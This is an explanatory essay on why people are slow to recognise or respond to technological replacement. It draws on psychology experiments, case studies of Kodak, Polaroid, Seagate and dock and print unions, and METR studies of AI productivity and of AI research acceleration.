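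As displacement approaches, the machine can do more of the work, change becomes more likely, and the signals become clearer. The experiments predict the delay described by the recognition argument only at this stage. Forecasts about bank tellers went wrong in this order. Some forecasters expected the decline too soon, and different forecasters later underestimated its speed.

A recognition lag of several years doesn't prove bad judgement, because even someone who reasons perfectly may need that long to recognise a transition. Suppose a trade has a 2 per cent chance of entering its decline each year, and one signal arrives a year. If d is 9, two years of signals that all point to decline are enough to make a decline more likely than not. If d is 1.5, it takes seven such years, and usually longer in practice, because noisy signals seldom all point the same way for seven years.

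What people watch partly determines how clear the signals are. For instance, counting foals gave much better evidence of the working horse's decline than counting grown horses.

Another problem with the comparison to coloured balls is that the bin switches all at once, whereas engines and chess programs improved a little every year. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault and colleagues find that people learn differently in environments that change continuously than in ones that change abruptly. For gradual change, it is more useful to know how well people extend a trend and remember where it started.

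### How well do people extend a trend?

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. If growth continued at the same rate, it would be about 22,000. Ninety per cent of people gave less than half that figure.

Participants' answers fitted a simple model in which people apply a constant growth rate that is much too low. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. The index they were extrapolating grew 2.7-fold a year. With a fifth of the exponent, it would grow only 1.22-fold a year and reach about 400 instead of 22,000. As the title indicates, showing people more data points didn't help.

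Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made much smaller errors when they saw the numbers inverted, as a falling series, although only about a quarter got the numerical versions right. A manager at the sorting office might therefore judge the machine's progress better from the falling cost of sorting a thousand letters than from the rising number of letters it sorts for a pound.

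A low answer about the pollution index may also have been sensible. A real index could hardly rise 150-fold in five years, so some people may have used what they knew about pollution and expected the growth to slow, instead of extrapolating the numbers. It is also reasonable to doubt that a new technology will keep growing at the same rate, since many growth curves flatten.

Savings and loans are a cleaner test, because a contract can fix the interest rate. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), found that most people expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years. At 5 per cent interest, £1,000 would become £3,000 after forty years if only the original sum earned interest, but about £7,000 with compound interest.

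*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) linked such errors to borrowing and saving, using an American survey in which people estimated the interest rate implied by a set of loan repayments. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid in twelve monthly instalments of $100 looks like it charges 20 per cent interest, but the rate is about 35 per cent a year because the borrower owes less each month. Households that underestimated the rate by more also borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers allowed for income and other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the error persists when people's own money is at stake.

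Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. People continued linear trends precisely and with little bias, which is another reason to follow chess programs' ratings instead of their odds of winning.

### What if the idea of normal moves too?

People also judge change against their idea of normal, which can shift. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, examined more than two billion US Twitter posts. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but this increase was much smaller if the previous few years had been similar. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

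The posts still became more negative in temperatures that people had stopped remarking on. This suggests that people still felt the discomfort but no longer found it worth mentioning. But a post about the weather doesn't show what its writer thinks about the climate, and people who don't mention the heat may still know that summers are hotter than they used to be.

A moving baseline can hide a steady trend indefinitely. If a quantity changes at a constant rate and people compare it with its level some years earlier, then

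change that people notice = yearly change × age of the baseline

A chess program that gains 50 rating points a year will always look 250 points better than it did five years earlier, whether it is 1,000 points behind the champion or about to overtake. Nobody seems to have tested whether people's baselines shift as fast for machines as they do for weather.

The way a record is presented can partly correct for this. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people either a curve of a town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake froze each year. Both reflected the same warming. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher, a small to moderate effect.

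Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record worked by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. It makes a change easier to notice but could mislead people about how quickly it happened. A list of the routes steamers had taken over would have been a useful record of this kind for a shipowner. The record also needs a threshold that the trend is about to cross. For most of the history of computer chess, programs were not close to beating the world champion, so a record of whether they had done so would not have shown their progress.

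### Do people see the new thing as the old one?

The recognition argument also holds that people mistake a new technology for a version of the old one. In the experiment that comes closest to this, Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students five playing cards each, some with the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card for a hundredth of a second at first, then for increasingly longer, up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

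Students took an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 milliseconds to recognise trick cards. They had identified every normal card within about a third of a second, but after a full second they still hadn't identified a tenth of the trick cards.

All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, for example by calling a red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts. Half saw the red spades and clubs as some colour between red and black, such as purple or "black in red light". A few became confused, and one could no longer tell whether the object shown was a playing card.

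Calling a red spade a heart is a little like calling the telephone an improvement in telegraphy. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn drew a similar comparison in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using the card experiment to illustrate how scientists overlook results that don't fit their theories. But the telephone comparison is imperfect, because the card was already a red spade when the student saw it, while the telephone was not yet a replacement for the telegraph in 1876. A student who has seen thousands of normal cards and no black hearts is also right to want a longer look before naming one.

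The replication record is another reason for caution. In FORRT's database of replications, the entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. They judged that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist seeing what is incongruous.

Unlike the people judging coloured balls, the students improved quickly. Recognising a trick card took 360 milliseconds when it was the first card they saw, 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice at the task can't explain most of this, because seeing normal cards first didn't help. Bruner and Postman concluded that the students had come to expect trick cards. Perhaps people who have lived through one replacement spot the next one sooner, but they might also raise more false alarms. The experiment didn't measure how often students saw tricks in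 normal cards after learning to expect them.

### Why do past signs look clearer than they were?

Anyone who studies recognition lag in history already knows which technology won. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some people nothing about the outcome, and told each of the others that one of the four had happened, often falsely. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome was, given the account.

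Everyone read the same account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21 per cent among people not told the outcome and 38 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. The reported ending made the same facts seem to point towards it. People told of different endings also considered different facts important.

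Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were. When the students were later asked to recall their answers, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened.

This bias lengthens any recognition lag a historian measures. In the sorting-office example, the evidence became convincing in year 10 by one account and in year 13 by another. Someone who knows that the clerks lost their jobs will find year 10 more persuasive, and will conclude that the clerks missed the change for seven years rather than four. A fair test therefore has to fix in advance what counts as enough evidence.

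### What is different in an industry?

A shipowner has to estimate the yearly chance that steam will take over his route, and how reliable coal consumption is as a sign of it, from a few past cases that may not resemble his own. People in the experiments were given the equivalent numbers and still made errors, so it would be surprising if people did better without them. They might well make different errors, though, and the ball studies can't show which.

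The people in the laboratory had no reason to prefer red balls to blue. Massey and Wu suggest that a shopkeeper with an interest in the old way of selling might react more slowly than an online rival who gains from the new one. They also point out that changing strategy costs money, unlike changing an answer on a screen. A company that moves late may therefore have judged the evidence correctly and waited because a mistaken move would have been expensive.

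Most of these experiments test people one at a time. In an industry, people watch one another, which can make them slower to react. In another experiment, students stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others did nothing. People in an industry can also learn from prices. A horse breeder in 1920 didn't have to work out the chance that tractors would replace horses, because the price of a grown horse already reflected what thousands of farmers were willing to pay.

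## Is the delay in seeing a shift or in acting on it?

A company that does nothing about a new technology may have failed to see it coming, or may have seen it and waited. Research budgets and internal reports sometimes show which happened, and Kodak's history has plenty of these records.

### What did Kodak know, and when?

In 1975 Steve Sasson, an engineer at the American film manufacturer Kodak, built a portable digital camera. It weighed about 8 pounds and took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Digital Photography*, Sasson told executives that digital cameras wouldn't catch on until they reached 2 million pixels, which he expected in 1990 or 1995. He recalls that they understood what this would do to the film business but thought it was too far off to worry about.

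Going from 10,000 pixels to 2 million takes between seven and eight doublings, so Sasson was assuming that the pixel count would double roughly every two to two and a half years. Ordinary cameras with 2 million pixels went on sale around 1999, a few years later than he expected. His estimate was still fairly good, and he made it by judging the digital camera by film's own standard, the sharpness of the picture.

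IEEE Spectrum's *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History* reports that his estimate was enough for Kodak to shelve the project, while Sony and Fuji carried on. Snopes found that Kodak held back largely because the camera wasn't ready to sell, rather than hiding it to protect film, as a popular story claims. The company did, however, question whether moving away from film was wise. In 1981 Sony introduced the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored pictures as a video signal, and Kodak restarted its own work.

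Kodak also had its head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, study the threat in about 1981. According to Chunka Mui's *How Kodak Failed* (2012), the study looked at the cost and quality of digital equipment and prints, and at whether different devices would work together. It concluded that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. American film sales kept growing until about 2000, so the company had almost twenty years.

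Both men told these stories long afterwards, and hindsight may have distorted them, but the evidence of Kodak's investment doesn't depend on memory. Kodak built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels in 1986, began selling a digital camera for professionals in 1991, and had spent about $5 billion on digital research by 1993. That spending is hard to reconcile with the usual accounts, which, as Vinokurova (2023) notes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, blame inertia and portray a company that underestimated how likely the change was.

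Kodak was much slower to give up film. In 1996 it launched Advantix, a system that could show users a digital preview of their pictures but still recorded them on film. Mui says it cost more than $500 million to develop and launch, and he sees it as an attempt to use digital technology to prop up film. Kodak didn't tell investors until 2003 that it would stop making big investments in film and would cut its dividend to pay for digital products. If Barabba's study counts as acknowledgement, the response lag was about 22 years, though with a lot of research in between.

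Profit margins explain much of the delay. Larry Matteson, a former Kodak executive, said that the company made about 70 cents on each dollar of film sales and could expect five cents at most from digital. At those rates, Kodak needed at least 14 dollars of digital sales to match the profit on one dollar of film sales, so each extra year of film was worth having. But once rivals sell good digital cameras, customers leave film whatever Kodak does, and the company can either accept the lower digital margin or lose the sales entirely.

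By 2001 Kodak was second only to Sony in American digital camera sales but reportedly lost $60 on every camera. Willy Shih, who ran its consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that few companies could make colour film, whereas almost anyone could buy the parts for a digital camera. Shih has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the losses support it. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and it isn't clear that moving faster into cameras would have prevented it.

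### How did Fujifilm differ?

Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, also lost its film business but survived. *The Last Kodak Moment?* (2012), an article in *The Economist*, describes the company's strategy of making as much money from film as possible while preparing for digital photography and developing other businesses. Film brought in about 60 per cent of Fujifilm's profits in 2000 and almost none a decade later. By then the company was using its knowledge of coatings to make films for flat screens, and its knowledge of how photographs fade to sell skin cream.

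Kodak and Fujifilm differed less in their timing than in their outcomes. Fujifilm made the largest cuts to its film business in the mid-2000s, after film sales had peaked and at about the time Kodak announced its own change of direction. Kodak had also moved into medicines long before Fujifilm's big move into them. It bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988 and sold it in 1994.

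So Fujifilm chose better businesses, and perhaps had better luck, since flat screens boomed just as film collapsed. Comparing two companies isn't enough to tell how much of Fujifilm's success came from foresight, but it does show that a firm can recognise a replacement in good time, respond to it, and still fail because it chose a poor response.

### What did Polaroid's managers miss?

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) studies Polaroid, which made instant cameras. Polaroid set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital imaging took 42 per cent of its research and development budget. By 1992 the company had a working prototype of a digital camera. The sensor Polaroid developed had 1.9 million pixels, when most competitors' sensors had about 480,000.

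Polaroid didn't bring a digital camera to market until 1996. It had always sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film. When staff proposed a digital camera that would make its profit on the hardware, senior managers asked where the film was. The camera's expected margin was 38 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for film. Managers also believed that customers would always want a physical print, and they invested in products that still produced one.

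Tripsas and Gavetti distinguish what a company can do from what its managers believe about how to make money. Polaroid's researchers learnt new skills quickly, partly because the managers valued long-term research, but the managers' beliefs about the business changed far more slowly. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes both Polaroid and Kodak in the 1990s as considering the proper response to digital imaging.

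Polaroid therefore fits the recognition argument better than Kodak does. Its managers knew that digital photography was coming but judged it by the standards of the film business. They recognised a new kind of camera about fifteen years before they accepted that it might leave them with no film to sell. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001, but this doesn't prove that the managers' beliefs caused the bankruptcy. Given what happened to Kodak, Polaroid might also have failed as a maker of digital cameras.

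### Why did disk-drive makers turn down smaller drives?

Kodak's managers had to guess what customers would want. Makers of computer disk drives instead asked their customers, and the answer misled them, according to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) by Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. In 1981, typical drives of two sizes compared as follows.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
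|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The companies that made 8-inch drives sold them to manufacturers of minicomputers, which were the size of a cabinet. Those customers cared about the first three rows and had no use for the smaller drive. Makers of desktop computers needed a small, cheap drive, so they cared about the last two rows. Most of the firms that sold to them were new. The capacity of the small drives then grew faster than minicomputer users needed, until the drives were good enough for minicomputers too.

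Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, later made the same choice. Its engineers built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in 1985, and its marketing staff showed them to its main customers, including IBM. These customers wanted more capacity in the space they already had. Seagate's managers lowered their sales forecasts and shelved the drive. Conner Peripherals, a new company, sold drives of this size for portable computers, and Seagate followed in early 1988.

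Seagate knew about the product because its own engineers had built it. In Christensen's account, good management caused the delay, because the company listened to its best customers and invested where the profits were.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked this account in *The Disruption Machine* (2014). She pointed out that Seagate's late start hardly ruined the company, which was the largest in the industry when Christensen's book came out in 1997. She also objected that he had picked his own cases and that his theory explains success and failure too easily. Supporters can use it to explain why a company that ignored a new product failed, and if the company survives, they can say that the disruption isn't over.

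In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked the theory against 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, consulting 79 experts on the industries concerned. They asked whether four conditions held: the incumbents were steadily improving their products, the products had come to exceed what customers needed, the incumbents could respond but didn't, and the newcomer's product then caused them to fail. Only seven of the 77 cases met all four.

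That is a severe result, though requiring four conditions at once is a strict test. If each condition held in 55 per cent of cases, independently of the others, about 9 per cent of cases, or seven out of 77, would meet all four. Many of the examples could therefore partly fit the theory, but a partial fit is a poor basis for predicting that a particular company will fail.

The critics cast more doubt on Christensen's claim that delay ruined established companies than on his claim that those companies knew about the new technology. Seagate knew about the small drive, waited about three years and remained a leading company. Waiting may have been a reasonable decision that did Seagate only tolerable harm.

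### Why do people stay in a room full of smoke?

Companies can weigh profits before they act, but people can also delay when they have almost nothing to lose by acting. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began coming through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the experiment after six minutes, by which time the smoke made it hard to see.

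| Who was in the room | Someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of groups:

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

The researchers also recorded when each student first noticed the smoke, which helps separate the two lags. A typical student noticed after 5 seconds when alone and after 20 when others were present, probably because people avoid looking around in company. That 15-second difference is a small part of six minutes, so nearly all of the groups' delay came after they had seen the smoke.

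But people can see smoke without recognising a fire. Students who hadn't reported the smoke later said they had taken it for steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. None mentioned a fire. We can't tell from their answers whether they saw calm faces around them and concluded that there was no danger, which would be a failure of recognition, or whether they suspected a fire, were afraid of looking foolish, and made up an excuse when asked.

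The usual explanations divide in a similar way. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an online textbook, lists diffusion of responsibility, where each person expects somebody else to act, and social inhibition, where uncertainty and other people's passivity keep people from acting. Diffusion of responsibility describes people who know that help is needed, while social inhibition can describe people who don't know.

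This experiment tested few groups. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled five decades of research in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and found that other people's presence reduced helping on average, but less so when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Most early signs that a trade is in decline are ambiguous, like smoke from a vent.

### Will there be a fire alarm for AI?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to make an argument about AI. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since alarms are often false. He argues that people still leave when they hear an alarm because it creates *common knowledge*. Everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that the others know it too, and can walk out without embarrassment.

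He then argues that no event will do this for AI as capable as people. Researchers don't agree on which achievement would show that such AI is close, and even the people building a technology can misjudge how near they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and two years later they flew. People who wait until everybody agrees that it's time to worry may therefore wait until the technology exists. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes his conclusion that such people will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

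The history of proposed thresholds gives him some support. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as achievements that people once thought would show that AGI was imminent. AI has now reached all of them without most people drawing that conclusion. But the same thing would have happened if the thresholds were bad. Excelling at chess turned out to require little general ability, so people who saw Deep Blue win in 1997 were right to carry on as before.

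Grace (2021) rejects the comparison in *Beyond fire alarms*. She takes no position on whether AI will have a fire alarm, and doubts that people are waiting for one. In her view, groups usually escape danger gradually. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking silly by speaking up early, and each of them makes it easier for the next person to speak. Surveys of AI researchers can also make speaking up easier, because they show people that others share their worry.

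Her examples include climate change, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, where people took precautions although no single moment had made it acceptable to worry. The ozone dates support her fairly well. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans could destroy ozone, the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and governments signed a first general treaty in March 1985. British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica that May. The discovery may have helped to produce the stricter agreement of 1987, and so worked a little like an alarm, but people had already been acting for years. However, people responded in all of these cases, so the examples can't show how often such a process stalls.

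Whether warnings spread or stall may depend on small differences between people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot. Suppose 100 people are privately worried. One will speak whatever the others do, one will speak after one other person has, one will speak after two others, and so on up to 99. Once the first person speaks, the rest follow one by one. But if the second person needs to hear two others instead of one, nobody follows the first. The second group then looks calm, even though it is almost as worried as the first.

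A group like Granovetter's second one can fail to act even when everyone in it sees the danger. In that case, Yudkowsky is mostly describing a response lag that outsiders would mistake for a recognition lag, because people who keep quiet seem not to have noticed. Grace's account predicts partial steps long before everybody agrees, and the pauses and open letters of 2026 are a chance to test it.

### How did longshoremen sell their work rules?

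Some groups have responded to machines early and together. Union rules on the US West Coast docks once required employers to assign eight men to each hatch, four working while four rested. When cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to move it to another pallet before loading it. In the early 1950s, the union and the employers began discussing how to share the gains from machinery, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

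They reached a settlement on 18 October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could bring in labour-saving machines, stop the double handling and cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four when machines moved the cargo. In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had promised in 1959, the total came to $29 million.

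The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours. It also paid for early retirement, a lump sum at normal retirement, and extra death and disability benefits. The bureau adds that the settlement prohibited layoffs caused by automation. The protection covered only fully registered workers, not newer or occasional ones. It didn't cover work lost in a recession, and the benefits would shrink in proportion if the money ran short.

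For six years the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week was hardly needed, because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million was left in the fund when the agreement ended in 1966. The union voted to distribute it as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next agreement raised the lump sum at retirement to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee.

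Containers then spread and, according to Waterfront Action, cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Longshoremen had given up their income guarantee just before they needed it. In July 1971 about 15,000 of them went on strike, largely over who would load and unload the containers, closing the ports for a total of 134 days. The bureau's *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974) describes the settlement, which guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary workers 18. The 1973 contract let employers reduce the workforce only as people left, unless the union agreed otherwise.

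The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen in the union fell 31 per cent, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. That is about 2 per cent a year, slow enough for retirements and departures to account for it. Most existing workers kept their jobs, and many of those jobs disappeared when they left. West Coast employers and the union made a similar bargain in 2002. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that at least 400 clerks would lose their positions to new technology but would receive training for other work and have a job until retirement.

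Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director from 1946 to 1967, wrote in 1979 that longshoremen had suffered only a temporary setback, and blamed it mainly on "unanticipated developments" (quoted in AJOT, a transport trade journal). He had helped to negotiate the agreement, so he was judging his own work. If he is right, the union recognised mechanisation early but underestimated the container, although the first container ships had sailed from California in 1958. Older members may instead have fully understood containers in 1966 and preferred $13,000 at retirement to a guarantee that would benefit younger men.

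### Why did New York's printers agree to automation?

New York's newspaper printers at first blocked the machines. Their union, Typographical Union No. 6, struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, partly over automation. Sherman's *The Long Goodbye* quotes the writer Tom Wolfe, then a newspaper reporter, who blamed the union for killing four of the city's seven papers. Newspapers also faced other pressures, such as television, so it is hard to know how many would have closed anyway.

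The union then won a veto over automated machinery. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages and the publisher removed the machine, according to TIME's *Unions*. These printers recognised the threat at least a decade before the machines replaced them, and responded by making the replacement too expensive.

A veto is valuable only while the employer can't operate without the people who hold it. In September 1973, according to History of Information, the union's leader, Bertram Powers, disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a trade show to look at the new photographic typesetting machines. A salesman told him they were good enough to make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974 the printers struck the *Daily News*, which still produced two million papers a day.

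Two months later, union members voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that gave the *Daily News* and *The New York Times* the right to automate fully (TIME's *The Press*). In exchange, the publishers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times* (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). The *Times* last used its 160 Linotypes, machines that cast lines of type in hot metal, on 2 July 1978. As on the docks, the guarantee protected existing workers but did not preserve their trade, which no longer needed new recruits.

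The printers waited until the machine could run without them and still got lifetime job guarantees, which counts against the idea that early recognition is always rewarded. They may have had some bargaining power left, since a newspaper that broke the union would have risked a long dispute with its other workers. The decade of delay also gave them years of wages, although if Wolfe is right, it hurt printers at the papers that closed. Both unions had something to trade, since employers gave one $29 million for its rules and the other lifetime jobs for its veto. Most workers whose jobs were threatened by a machine, including AT&T's telephone operators, had nothing of similar value to offer.

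### Which lag do these cases show?

| Case | Evidence of early recognition | Why they didn't act sooner | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | research restarted in 1981; Barabba's study | film was far more profitable | response |
| Polaroid | 42% of research budget by 1989 | managers expected profits to come from film | recognition, of the business |
| Seagate | its own prototypes in 1985 | main customers wanted larger capacity | response |
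| Smoke-filled room | students saw the smoke within seconds | calm companions, or fear of embarrassment | can't be told apart |
| Longshoremen | talks from the early 1950s | acted early, but gave up the guarantee in 1966 | none at first; can't be told apart for containers |
| New York printers | strike of 1962–63 | blocked the machines on purpose | neither |

Fujifilm is missing because it made its decisions at about the same time as Kodak, and only the results differ. If its restructuring in the 2000s counts as the response, Fujifilm also had a long and profitable response lag.

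The companies in the table employed engineers and market researchers to look for new technology, so it would be surprising if they had missed it. They are also famous partly because their early knowledge makes a good story. A firm that never noticed a threat leaves no prototype or internal study to write about, so well-documented cases probably overstate how often firms see a replacement coming.

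When waiting is unprofitable, people's actions are better evidence of what they believe. Kodak and Seagate earned money from the old product while they waited, so their delay is weak evidence of what they believed. A horse breeder who kept rearing colts for a falling market would have lost money, and many breeders left the trade early. Polaroid is the clearest case of recognition lag here because its managers rejected a camera their own researchers had ready, on the grounds that it used no film.

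## Is the shift in AI being recognised in time?

Nobody yet knows how many people AI will replace at work, so researchers can't measure the recognition lag from a date of displacement, as they can for horses or telephone operators. They can still check whether people's beliefs about AI match what it does now. Software is the best place to check, because developers adopted AI tools early and several teams have measured the results.

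### Do developers know how much AI speeds them up?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then decided whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

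Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

These developers knew fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and they misjudged only the effect of AI. Outside experts were even further off. A group of 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

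Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. In the earlier example of a person checking a machine, the only harm from checking was new mistakes, but here checking also took time. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence either way.

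The result applies to people who knew their projects extremely well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on small or unfamiliar ones. One participant wrote in a post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that they held back tasks that felt important or daunting, so as not to risk having to do them without AI. If AI helps most with such tasks, the trial overstated the slowdown. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down at the start of the trial, but found this much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

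METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

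Both later estimates are compatible with no change. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI increasingly refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. With AI, the work takes 80 hours instead of 100. But if the developer withholds those 40 tasks from the trial, the trial will show no time saved.

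METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Even so, refusing to work without a tool is a sign that people value it, though not proof that it saves time. The developers in the first trial also believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

### Can people overrate AI and still underrate its progress?

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. It asked about speed and value separately. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project.

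The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could see public work from only two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

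These answers may well be too high, but METR used the same wording to ask about other years. The median respondent put the value of their work at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The multiple rose by 54 per cent in the first year, and respondents expected it to rise by 25 per cent in the second. If it kept growing at the first year's rate, it would reach about 3.1 by March 2027.

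So people may overestimate how much AI helps them today and still underestimate how quickly it is improving. The second error would resemble the low forecasts in the pollution experiment, where people extended exponential growth at much too low a rate. But respondents might instead reasonably expect progress to slow down, or their memories of 2025 could be wrong. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unusual.

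### Who noticed that AI research was speeding up?

AI companies have the best data on their own progress. Anthropic let METR examine some of it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According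 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

Many of the people who follow AI most closely had not expected a substantial acceleration in AI R&D. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, and thinks anyone who was had misjudged the earlier evidence.

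That judgement is a little harsh. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The argument failed once the unreleased models were included, but outsiders couldn't see those. Much of the delay outside the company was therefore a data lag.
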